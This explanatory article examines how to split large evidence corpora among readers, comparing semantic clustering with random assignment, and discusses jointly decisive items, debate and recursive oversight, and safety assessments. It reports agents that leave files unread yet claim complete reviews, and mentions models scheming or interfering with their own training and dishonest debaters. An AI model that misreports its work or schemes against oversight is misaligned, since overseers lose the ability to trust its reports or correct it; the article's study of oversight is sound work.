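# Semantic clustering and random assignment for evidence that decides a question only in combination

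## Why large bodies of evidence are read in blocks

Semantic clustering and random assignment are two rules for dividing a large body of evidence among readers who each see only part of it. The evidence has to be divided when answering a question requires more material than one reader can go through carefully, such as the files of a company under investigation or the experiments that bear on the safety of an AI system. Readers examine the parts separately, and a judge answers the question from their reports. For most documents it makes little difference who reads them, but some settle a question only in combination. For example, a memo might state that a company tested a whole batch of brake parts in the first week of March, while a spreadsheet of meter readings shows that the test bench drew no power that week. A reader who sees both will suspect that the company falsified its test records,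 but a reader who sees only one has little reason to report it.

An item is a single piece of evidence, such as a memo, a table, a log or a paper, and the corpus is the whole collection. A block is a set of items that one reader examines together and reports on. The reader can be a person, an AI model or a debate between two models. A round divides the whole corpus into blocks so that each item is read exactly once. Merging combines the reports on separate blocks into one conclusion. If there are too many reports for the judge, intermediate readers first merge them in groups, and the judge sees only the output of the last level. Items are jointly decisive if together they settle a question that none of them moves much alone, and they are the hard case for any scheme that reads evidence in blocks.

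### What a single reader can take in

Large bodies of evidence may still need to be divided, even though language models now accept very long inputs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which is enough for several long novels. A token is a short piece of text, usually a little less than a word. The evidence from a large investigation or a research field can exceed that limit, and a model may read a text poorly even when it fits.

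How well a model reads a long input depends on the question as well as the length. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on several kinds of task. The model could still find a single phrase in a very long stretch of unrelated text. On questions whose answer depended on almost every line, it scored 44 out of 100 with 131,000 tokens of input. On questions that required comparing almost every pair of entries, it scored 0.1 with only 32,000 tokens, far below its limit of 272,000. Its score on the pair questions rose to 58 when it could write code that cut the input into pieces and passed them to further model calls, and to 76 when those calls could go up to three levels deep. Newer models may well score higher, but the order of difficulty will probably hold. Looking for two documents that contradict each other is like the hardest of these tasks, because it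 requires comparing pairs.

Models also skip material they are asked to review. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran twelve models as agents on five file-review tasks, each small enough to fit in the model's input. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final response or did not mention the gap. Some of the defects planted in the files could be found only by connecting lines from several places. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all its evidence had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The tasks were designed to be demanding, so these rates do not apply to every review.

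Instructing six of the models to delegate parts of the work to subagents raised the share of complete reviews, but the reports on incomplete reviews were no more candid than before. Having someone else assign the blocks in advance goes further, because that person can check that every item went to a reader.

Search is another way around the problem. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software splits documents into passages, indexes them and gives the model only those it estimates to be relevant. This works for a document that looks important by itself, but it can miss the meter readings, which look irrelevant to anyone who has not yet seen the memo.

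### Merging over several levels

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reported an early large trial of reading novels in parts. It used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could take in 2,048 tokens, while the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then summarised the summaries in groups, repeating this until one summary covered the book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of roughly five to ten, so a few levels were enough even for books of several hundred thousand words.

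During training, people rating a summary needed to read only the text summarized in that step. Wu and colleagues estimated that feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than fifty times as much per data point. Raters gave just over 5% of the best model's book summaries six points out of seven, but its average summary was rated well below the human ones, and details too minor for any one chapter summary could be missing from the book summary.

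Wu and colleagues could split a novel into consecutive sections because its text already has an order. A body of evidence has no such order, so whoever divides it has to choose a rule, and that rule determines which items any reader will see together in their original form.

### Debate and recursive oversight

Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems face the same problem of a judge who cannot read everything. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Debate and recursive oversight both try to reduce a question too big for the judge to one the judge can handle.

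*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a single debate follows one path through it, because each side attacks the weakest point it can find in the other's argument. If there is more material than the judge can view, the debaters reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, where debaters who revealed six pixels raised the accuracy of the judge, a simple classifier, from 59.4% to 88.9%. Results with more realistic judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their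 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, while a single adviser arguing for one answer brought no such gain. Weaker AI judges improved in some settings and got worse in others. Those debates had only three short turns a side, on scientific and technological topics, so no debater had to find anything in a large corpus.

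Recursive oversight breaks a question into smaller ones and combines their answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. The assistant then learns to produce by itself what the person and the copies produced together, and the cycle repeats with the stronger assistant. When a question comes with material too long for the person to read, such as a hundred-page design document, Christiano and colleagues hope that the person can keep splitting until each remaining question depends on "only isolated facts" from the text. Their experiments used five toy problems, each with a hand-coded way of splitting it, and could not test that hope. Jointly decisive items are a direct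 problem for this approach because no isolated fact gives the answer and nobody knows in advance which two facts to ask about.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate protocol that limits how much an argument can depend on single pieces of evidence, and uses published papers as an example. One debater, Alice, defends a claim that is true if most papers in a field correctly support it, and she says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. When her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from her two thirds, the probability that she lied about it is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4, so a few draws will probably expose her. If Alice had instead claimed a majority of 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the result, and Bob would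 have to check all 50. Under the protocol he doesn't have to, because Alice loses if he shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in individual pieces of evidence.

Under this rule, someone who has already found the memo and the spreadsheet can support the charge of falsification with two sub-claims, one about each document. The opposite claim, that no two documents in the corpus conflict, needs a separate sub-claim for every pair. A few thousand documents make millions of pairs, any one of which could overturn the claim, and an argument with that structure loses under the protocol. Debate can therefore help check a combination only after somebody has found it.

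### Safety assessments that rest on correlated research

The case for worrying about combinations of evidence in AI oversight comes mainly from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. This research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment will probably draw on many research outputs of different kinds. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where all four authors work, expects to combine theoretical guarantees with tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internals.

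Each of these outputs carries some uncertainty, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the uncertainties are correlated. Papers share assumptions and methods, the agents that write them share weights and training data, and the people who review them share biases. Their example is a set of ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper had, say, a three-in-ten chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If the papers were all wrong exactly when the shared theory was wrong, the chance would be three in ten. An assessor who treats the papers as independent will therefore be far too confident, even if each paper states its own uncertainty accurately.

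The assessor also cannot rely on comparing papers two at a time. Bowkis and colleagues remark that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes on a card whether they matched. Any two of the three facts (the result of each toss and whether they matched) are statistically independent, yet any two determine the third. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had excluded this possibility fail together.

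One response is to read less of the evidence. The fewer pieces of evidence an assessment needs, the simpler their dependencies, so an agent might pick a small sample of key papers for humans to combine. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this spares the assessor the difficulty of combining many correlated outputs, but the assessor has to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most. That trust would be riskier if two papers decided the question only in combination, since an agent that rates papers one by one would have no reason to pick either.

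They also doubt that existing oversight protocols can combine the evidence. Debate, as they describe it, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so the claim holds if every step does. In a safety assessment, however, each subtask returns a probability, and combining the probabilities requires knowing how they depend on one another. One of their suggestions for further research is a "compactification" of the corpus, in which an agent writes a few new research outputs and is scored on how well another agent can predict the original papers' conclusions from them. This would be a kind of merging in which the score tests the result. The paper reports no experiments on compactification, and its case against existing protocols is based on reasoning about how they work.

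Bowkis and colleagues consider papers with correlated errors, which need not be jointly decisive, and do not discuss how to fill blocks. But correlated error and joint decisiveness are both properties of a set of items, and nobody can detect either by reading one item alone. If readers see the original items only within their own blocks, the rule for filling the blocks determines which of these dependencies a reader can observe directly and which someone would have to reconstruct from reports.

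### Two rules for filling the blocks

A corpus of 2,401 items, averaging 1,000 tokens each, comes to 2.4 million tokens, more than twice what Claude Fable 5.2 accepts. If the corpus is divided into 49 blocks of 49 items, each block is about 49,000 tokens and fits easily. The judge wants to know whether the company falsified its test records. Only the memo about the brake parts and the spreadsheet of meter readings, taken together, can settle that question, and they are one of 2,881,200 possible pairs in the corpus.

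A rule that groups items by content needs a measure of likeness. The usual one starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts it treats as alike lie close together. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two embeddings, *u* and *v*, point in the same direction:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the product of the lists' lengths, treating each list as an arrow. The result is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, while that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0.

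Semantic clustering fills each block with items whose embeddings or topics are close, while random assignment fills the blocks by chance. The choice between them depends on which is more likely to give the same reader both the memo and the spreadsheet, how much reading that takes, and whether the reader will then notice that the documents conflict.

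## What makes items of evidence jointly decisive

The memo about the brake parts and the spreadsheet of meter readings are very useful together but almost useless apart. Economists define this kind of relation precisely by measuring how much a decision improves when someone sees certain evidence first. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. She might check a barometer, look at the sky, do both or do neither. For each set of observations, one can calculate how well she will do on average if she makes the best choice given what she knows.

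Write *v*(*S*) for that average result when she sees the set of items *S*, so that *v*(∅) is the result when she relies only on her prior beliefs. The interaction between two items *a* and *b* is

*v*(*ab*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(∅)

The interaction between *a* and *b* is the gain from *b* for someone who already has *a*, minus the gain from *b* for someone who has nothing. Items with a positive interaction are complements, because each makes the other more useful, and items with a negative interaction are substitutes. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, since each is less useful to the commuter once she has the other. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) tend to be complements. Neither by itself is a very good guide to rain, but rain is much more likely when the two are close together.

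Jointly decisive items are an extreme kind of complement, in which *v*(*a*) and *v*(*b*) are barely above *v*(∅), while *v*(*ab*) is close to the result of someone who knows the answer. Chen and Waggoner's simplest example amounts to guessing, for one point, whether two fair coins landed the same way. Someone who has seen neither coin, or only one, is right half the time, and someone who has seen both is always right, so the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the question is instead how a single coin landed, and the two items are accurate reports of that coin, either report is enough and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

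Whether items are complements depends on the question. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) counted two signals as complements or substitutes only if the relation held for every decision based on them. Chen and Waggoner define the relation for a single decision, which suits documents better because a document usually deals with several matters. In one of their examples, two items both give the answer to question 1, and each also gives a different one of two coin tosses that together answer question 2. If a correct answer to question 1 earns one point and a correct answer to question 2 earns *w* points, the interaction is (*w* − 1)/2. The items are therefore substitutes when question 1 is worth more and complements when question 2 is worth more.

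### The memo and the spreadsheet in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each document should change a judge's belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge starts with a probability of 0.10 that a company falsified its test records. Whether or not the company falsified them, the corpus has a 0.5 chance of containing a memo that reports tests in the first week of March, and the same chance of containing a spreadsheet that shows the test bench idle that week. If the company is honest, the corpus will usually contain one or the other, because the company either ran the tests or didn't, so the chance of finding both is only 0.01. If the company falsified its records, the chance of finding both is 0.4.

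For a judge who finds the memo and does not know whether the spreadsheet exists, the probability of falsification is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.10

The memo has changed nothing, and the same calculation applies to the spreadsheet. For a judge who finds both, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.4) / (0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.040 / 0.049 ≈ 0.82

| What the corpus contains | Chance if the company falsified | Chance if it did not | Probability of falsification afterwards |
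|---|---|---|---|
| Both documents | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Only the memo | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Only the spreadsheet | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Someone who knew that the corpus contained the memo and no spreadsheet could lower the probability to 0.02. A reader with a single block never knows this, because the spreadsheet may be in another block, so that reader leaves the probability at 0.10 and has nothing to report.

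If the judge earns one point for a correct verdict, the average score without evidence is 0.90, from always finding the company innocent. Learning whether one of the documents exists leaves it at 0.90, while learning about both raises it to 0.962. The interaction is therefore 0.062, out of the 0.10 that perfect knowledge could add. Half of this gain comes from the case in which neither document exists. That case is as suspicious as having both only because each document has a chance of exactly 0.5. If that chance were 0.4 and the chances of having both stayed the same, finding both would still raise the probability of guilt to 0.82, but learning that neither existed would raise it only to 0.24.

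Suppose a filter scores each document by how much more likely it is under falsification than under innocence, and passes only the top few hundred to the judge. The memo and the spreadsheet each score 0.5/0.5 = 1, the same as a canteen menu, and any document with a slight bearing on the question ranks above them. A more accurate filter would not help, because 1 is the correct score for each document alone.

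Choosing sets of documents instead of single ones is hard in general. Chen and Waggoner study a decision-maker who can acquire only some of the available signals and can query the value of any set. When the signals are substitutes, a fast algorithm can always find a selection worth at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best one. When they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best value unless the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of signals. This impossibility result applies when combinations can be any size. Trying every pair is feasible for a moderate-sized corpus, but the example corpus has 2.3 billion triples.

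### Correlated items that are not jointly decisive

In the original example, finding both the memo and the spreadsheet is 40 times as likely if the company falsified something as if it did not, so finding both raises the judge's odds of falsification from 1:9 to 40:9. Correlation alone would not make the items jointly decisive. If they turned up together with probability 0.4 whether or not the company had falsified anything, they would be clearly correlated, but finding both would leave the judge's probability of falsification at 0.10.

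Correlation often makes evidence worth less. Suppose two witnesses each give a statement that is four times as likely if the company falsified its records as if it didn't. If the witnesses are independent, the first statement raises the probability of falsification from 0.10 to 0.31, and the second raises it to 0.64. If the second witness only repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.31. The alignment papers that worry Bowkis and colleagues are like the second witness. But treating correlated items as independent can also make an assessor too cautious. Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios for the memo and the spreadsheet gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the probability stays at 0.10 even when the assessor has both documents.

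Independent items can also be complements if the decision has a threshold. Suppose a judge acts only when the probability exceeds 0.5, and it takes two independent witnesses to raise it that far. This case is easier to handle, because each statement visibly moves the probability and a filter would keep both. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that a source which cannot change the decision by itself never lowers the value of another source, and they give an example in which it raises that value by a quarter. In the example, the first source tends to rule out one of three possible states of the world, leaving the two that the other source is good at telling apart.

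Their measure updates the decision-maker's belief after the first source, then values the second source as if its reliability did not depend on what the first one showed. Shah and colleagues note that this gives the true interaction only if the sources are independent given the state of the world. For the memo and the spreadsheet, it gives exactly zero, because the memo leaves the belief at 0.10, where the spreadsheet alone is worthless. The full formula gives 0.062. Software that chose documents one at a time by this measure would therefore assign no value to looking for the spreadsheet after finding the memo.

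### Contradictions, chains and triples

The simplest jointly decisive items contradict each other directly. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) studies conflicts among documents retrieved for a language model. In one of its examples, one text says that the Detroit Shock won the 2003 WNBA championship, while another says that the Los Angeles Sparks beat Detroit in the finals. The two texts describe the same event and share most of their names. The memo and the spreadsheet conflict less openly, since one is about brake parts and the other about electricity. A reader can see the conflict only by knowing that the test bench cannot run without power.

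Items that don't conflict can also form a chain through a shared middle term. Suppose a bank record shows that a consultancy paid a safety inspector, and a company register shows that the brake manufacturer owns the consultancy. Together they suggest that the manufacturer paid the inspector, which neither document states. The consultancy's name is the middle term, and it may be the only thing the two documents have in common.

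In a third kind of combination, which Gokul and colleagues call a conditional contradiction, one document makes two others conflict. In their example, one document says that a family takes a tropical holiday every winter, and another says that the family goes skiing every winter. Both can be true unless a third document says that the family takes only one holiday a year, always in winter. Any two of the three documents are consistent, so the interaction formula for pairs can be close to zero for every pair, and a search through all the pairs in a corpus would miss the contradiction.

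People may find these triples hard to recognise. Gokul and colleagues had a language model write the contradictions, then showed two expert annotators a sample containing only documents that were supposed to conflict. The annotators recognised 84 of 100 contradictions within one document or between two, but only 17 of 40 conditional ones. Gokul and colleagues took the misses as a sign that the contradictions were subtle. They checked the 16 misses among the simpler kinds and found real contradictions, but they report no such check of the 23 conditional misses. The holiday example works only if the family has to travel to ski, and another example in the paper has identical text for the two documents that are meant to exclude each other. The low recognition rate for conditional contradictions probably reflects both difficult triples and faulty ones.

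### Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best-known chain in medical research links fish oil to Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. The information scientist Don Swanson published it in 1986. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such links, describes the reasoning. A few articles reported that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood and red blood cells that did not deform easily. Other articles, whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, showed that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more deformable. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another middle term, the tendency of blood platelets to clump, which is high in the patients and which fish oil reduces. Swanson combined these findings into the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with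 Raynaud's.

Swanson called this undiscovered public knowledge. *MKEM*, a paper on mining medical publications, describes it as useful information that is apparent from two sets of articles together but not from either alone. The sets were also disjoint. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, this means that they had no articles in common and that researchers in one field were unaware of the other. Swanson later found similar links, including one between magnesium and migraine.

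The articles are complements for the question of whether fish oil is worth testing on Raynaud's patients. An article on the patients' blood gives no reason to think of fish oil, and one on fish oil and blood gives no reason to think of Raynaud's. Together they justify a trial but don't settle how it will turn out, so they fall short of being jointly decisive.

Chains of this kind are also common. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested automatic rankings of the concepts linked only indirectly to Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by the number of middle terms it shared with the disease and 1,512th by a measure based on mutual information. For migraine, magnesium ranked 166th and 458th on the same measures. The paper cautions against treating Swanson's hypotheses as the only correct output of such a method. Even so, a researcher working down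 the first list would have looked at about a thousand other candidates before reaching fish oil. Bringing the right items together does not guarantee that anyone will pick them out from the other combinations.

Swanson's case is also easier than that of the memo and the spreadsheet because several articles reported on the patients' blood, several reported on the effects of fish oil, and one from each group was enough to suggest the link. Articles within each literature were substitutes for one another, while the two literatures were complements. If a rule for filling blocks separates one such pair of articles, another pair may still end up in the same block. Detecting the falsified test records depends on a single pair, the memo and the spreadsheet, so a rule that would have brought together enough articles to suggest Swanson's link could still miss the falsification.

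### Debate when an argument needs every step

Some designs for debate between AI systems work best when an argument has more evidence than it needs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one. For example, a debater who falsely says that a huge number is prime can split the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the claims is false, but finding which one would require factoring the number.

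In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question small enough for a human to judge. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a probability of 99%. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little.

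The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. If her conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, a doubt of 1% about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest prover can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion's probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see whether the overall result changes. By that standard, the case against the brake company is fragile, because leaving out either document takes the probability from 0.82 back to 0.10.

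The 2025 version of the paper showed how to make an argument stable if every human judgement in it has many independent pieces of supporting evidence. A majority vote among the pieces is then still right when an occasional piece is wrong. But each piece has to support the right answer by itself with a probability well above one half, and the memo alone doesn't favour either answer. The memo and the spreadsheet could count together as one piece, but the charge would then need several more such pairs. How to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent is also an open problem, according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda.

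A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem and measures stability by a number, ρ. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are off by at most a small amount ε, his probability for the conclusion can be off by at most ρε. For a conclusion that needs all of *q* subclaims, ρ equals *q*, while for a majority vote among them it is below 2. In a debate with *d* levels, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), so a large ρ leaves almost no guaranteed reward to train on.

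The charge of falsification does reasonably well by this measure, because its two subclaims make ρ only 2. The claim that the corpus is free of conflicts does as badly here as under the protocol of Li and colleagues. It has one subclaim for every pair of documents, so an honest prover's guaranteed reward is less than one part in 2.8 million. Repeatedly halving the list of pairs does not help, because ρ is then 2 at each of 22 levels, and 2²² is more than four million. The protocol is still safe, in that it would not reward the claim if it were false, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable. But it is not useful for this claim, because it would also fail to reward the claim if it were true.

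## When jointly decisive items look dissimilar

Two items are jointly decisive because of what someone can conclude from them together, whereas their similarity depends on how an embedding model represents the text of each. A pair can be jointly decisive, similar, both or neither, as these invented examples show.

| | Similar embeddings | Dissimilar embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| **Jointly decisive** | Two abstracts about smoking and kidney cancer, one reporting a higher risk and the other no difference | A memo cancelling a contract, and a table listing a later payment to the supplier's account number |
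| **Not jointly decisive** | Two newspaper reports of the same product recall | A canteen menu and a lift maintenance log |

The two abstracts together show that published findings conflict, which neither can show alone. They share a subject, a vocabulary and a format, so almost any grouping by content would put them in the same block. The memo and the table together show that the company paid for a contract it had cancelled. But the memo is prose about a supplier and the table lists dates, account numbers and amounts, so the two may have no words in common.

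### What pulls embeddings apart

A simplified model shows how two such items end up far apart. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of three independent parts. Topic makes up 60% of the squared length, format and genre 30%, and details such as dates 10%. The cosine similarity of two items is then the sum of the percentages for the parts they have in common. Two memos about brake parts that concern different weeks have a similarity of 0.9. The memo about the brake tests and the spreadsheet of meter readings have only the week in common, so their similarity is 0.1, even though a reader needs the week to connect them.

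The percentages above are invented, but Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, also treat an embedding as a sum of content, source and other influences. They clustered newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders. Human coders had already sorted these documents into 21 policy areas, so if the clusters followed policy, each would contain mostly one area. With one of the better models, only 33% of documents belonged to the most common area in their cluster. This rose to 48% after they transformed the embeddings so that no linear classifier could tell the three sources apart. The clusters improved for all ten models they tested, so source had been affecting the clusters in every one.

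Length also matters because one list of numbers has to represent the whole document. Suppose a model averaged the embeddings of a report's ten paragraphs, all on unrelated subjects. A memo identical to one of those paragraphs would have a similarity of only 1/√10, or about 0.32, to the report. Real models do not simply average, but they can also lose details. *OmniEVIE* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial table in which only a header and one cell matter.

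Finally, the inference that links two items may be missing from both. Neither the memo nor the spreadsheet mentions that the test bench needs electricity. A model embeds each document separately, so each embedding would have to reflect this connection without information from the other document. *Association ≠ Similarity* (Dury, 2026) gives the example of a passage about a film director and another about a city's population. A question about the director's birthplace may require both, but little in their wording connects them.

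### The same content as text and as an image

To isolate the effect of format, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, replaced a growing share of the texts in a search collection with screenshots of the same texts. They ranked the documents with CLIP, a model that embeds texts and images in a shared space, and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents were nearer the top. The score was 0.22 when every document was text, 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, and 0.36 when all were screenshots.

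CLIP could evidently read the screenshots, since it did best when the corpus contained only screenshots. But a text query was closer to irrelevant texts than to relevant screenshots, so the few remaining texts ranked first. When Li and colleagues set the similarity of every screenshot to zero, they got almost the same curve. Texts and images also formed separate clusters in the embedding space, so a clustering algorithm would probably group a mixed corpus largely by format.

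Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, found a similar drop in newer models, including ones built on large vision-language models. They replaced images of charts and slides with descriptions written by a language model, which makes the test less exact because a description can omit things. Adding irrelevant texts to a collection of images did much more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant images.

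### Similarity between texts and tables

A spreadsheet stored as text should cause less trouble for semantic clustering than a scanned one. *SAGE* (Titiya, Khoja and colleagues, 2026) reports average content similarities for OTT-QA, a set of questions about texts and tables from Wikipedia: 0.389 between two pieces of text, 0.404 between two tables, and 0.350 between a text and a table. Texts and tables were only slightly less similar to each other than to their own kind.

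These averages are hard to interpret because Titiya and colleagues do not state which pairs the averages cover. The corpus has 22,886 pieces, which form about 262 million pairs, but the number of links kept at each cut-off implies that the links were chosen from only about 3.1 million candidate pairs. If the averages cover only the candidates or the links kept, the averages for all pairs are probably lower. The averages also do not separate pairs that answer a question together from other pairs, so they provide little evidence of how similar jointly decisive items are.

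In the system Titiya and colleagues tested, a language model first writes a topic, a title and a list of entities for each piece of text, and descriptions of each table and its columns. The system embeds these and links two pieces if their similarity is in the top 5% on any of several measures. To answer a question, it runs an ordinary search and then adds the most promising pieces linked to the results. When both methods returned 20 pieces, this found 5.7 percentage points more of the relevant evidence than an ordinary search alone. With 100 pieces, it found 2.8 points more. Titiya and colleagues also tested the system on STaRK, which covers shopping, academic and biomedical data. The largest gain was 8.5 points, on shopping questions, when an AI agent ran the first search. When an ordinary search came first, the academic and biomedical results changed by between −0.7 and +1.4 points.

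Most of the links come from similarity, so these gains suggest that evidence can look unlike the question but often resemble other evidence for the same answer. This is encouraging for semantic clustering, which depends on similarity between items.

*ReGround* (2026) used embeddings to compare reviewers' comments on scientific papers with the passages, figures or tables they discussed, using captions to represent the figures and tables. The average similarity was 0.377. Without a similarity score for unrelated pairs, it's unclear how far this is above the background level, but many comments evidently share little wording with what they discuss.

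### Why cosine similarity does not pick out contradictions

Contradictory items can be very similar, and cosine similarity cannot distinguish them from items that agree. *SPARSECL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that cosine similarity is roughly transitive. If *A* and *B* have a similarity of 0.95, and so do *B* and *C*, then *A* and *C* must have a similarity of at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.81. Contradiction is not transitive, because a sentence and its paraphrase can both contradict a third sentence without contradicting each other. So no embedding can place contradictory texts close together and all other texts far apart.

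Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage in two collections. They then tested whether a search starting from one paraphrase could find the contradictions. Ranking passages by cosine similarity with standard models scored about 0.60 out of 1. A ranking that put the other two paraphrases first and the three contradictions next would score 0.62, so the standard models were probably finding the right group of passages but not distinguishing the contradictions from the paraphrases.

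The remedy is a second embedding, trained so that contradictory texts differ sharply in a few coordinates and hardly at all in the rest. Scores rose above 0.90 when cosine similarity was combined with a measure of how concentrated the differences are. The gains were smaller on real arguments and counterarguments from a debating website, where one model's score rose from 0.725 to 0.797.

The original 0.60 is less of a problem for filling blocks than it seems, because the contradictory passages only need to be near each other and the reader can look for the conflict. But GPT-4 wrote these contradictions as altered versions of the same passage, so they resemble the kidney cancer abstracts. The memo and the spreadsheet differ in subject and format as well as in what they imply, so there is no reason to expect their differences to be confined to a few coordinates.

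### Supporting passages of multi-step questions

Questions that need several passages provide a more direct test, because annotators have recorded which passages belong together. In *SiReRAG*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, each of which needs two to four passages. They clustered all the passages by their embeddings, allowing a passage to be in more than one cluster. Only 19% of the pairs of passages supporting the same question shared a cluster. When they clustered by topics that GPT-4o had assigned, the share was 14%. About 23% of the pairs shared a cluster under at least one of the two methods.

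Zhang and colleagues do not report how many pairs would have shared a cluster by chance, so their experiment cannot show how much better the clusters were than random assignment. However, when they also counted the misleading passages that come with each question, which look relevant but aren't needed, the share of pairs kept together fell from 19% to 11%. Passages that were needed together were therefore more likely to share a cluster than passages that only looked relevant to the same question.

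Most measurements on HotpotQA, a similar set with two supporting passages per question, compare the passages with the question instead of with each other. In Dury's test, a search by cosine similarity placed both passages in the top five for 68% of the questions. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) studied questions where one passage leads to another that contains the answer. Embeddings were better at distinguishing the first passage from irrelevant ones (0.927) than the second (0.796), because the question usually names the first passage's subject.

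HotpotQA is also an easier case than the falsified test records. First, the supporting documents often share unusual words. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) linked texts that shared a rare term, and found a chain from the question through one document to the other in about 20% of cases and a mixture of links in another 63%. Second, many of the pairs are not complements. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined 200 questions of a kind that supposedly needs a chain, and judged that only 27% did. People who saw only one of the two supporting passages scored 82 out of 100, compared with 87 for people who saw both.

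*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) measured how search results change as the evidence for a claim becomes more spread out. GPT-4o-mini selected up to three sentences as the best evidence for each claim. For claims in the introductions of Wikipedia biographies, it chose from the rest of the article, and for claims in the body, it chose from the sources the article cited. The search scores below are out of 100 and come from ColBERTv2, a model that compares texts word by word.

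| Evidence sentences | Claims in the introduction | Claims in the body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| 2 | 57.3 | 66.1 |
| 3 | 33.7 | 48.3 |

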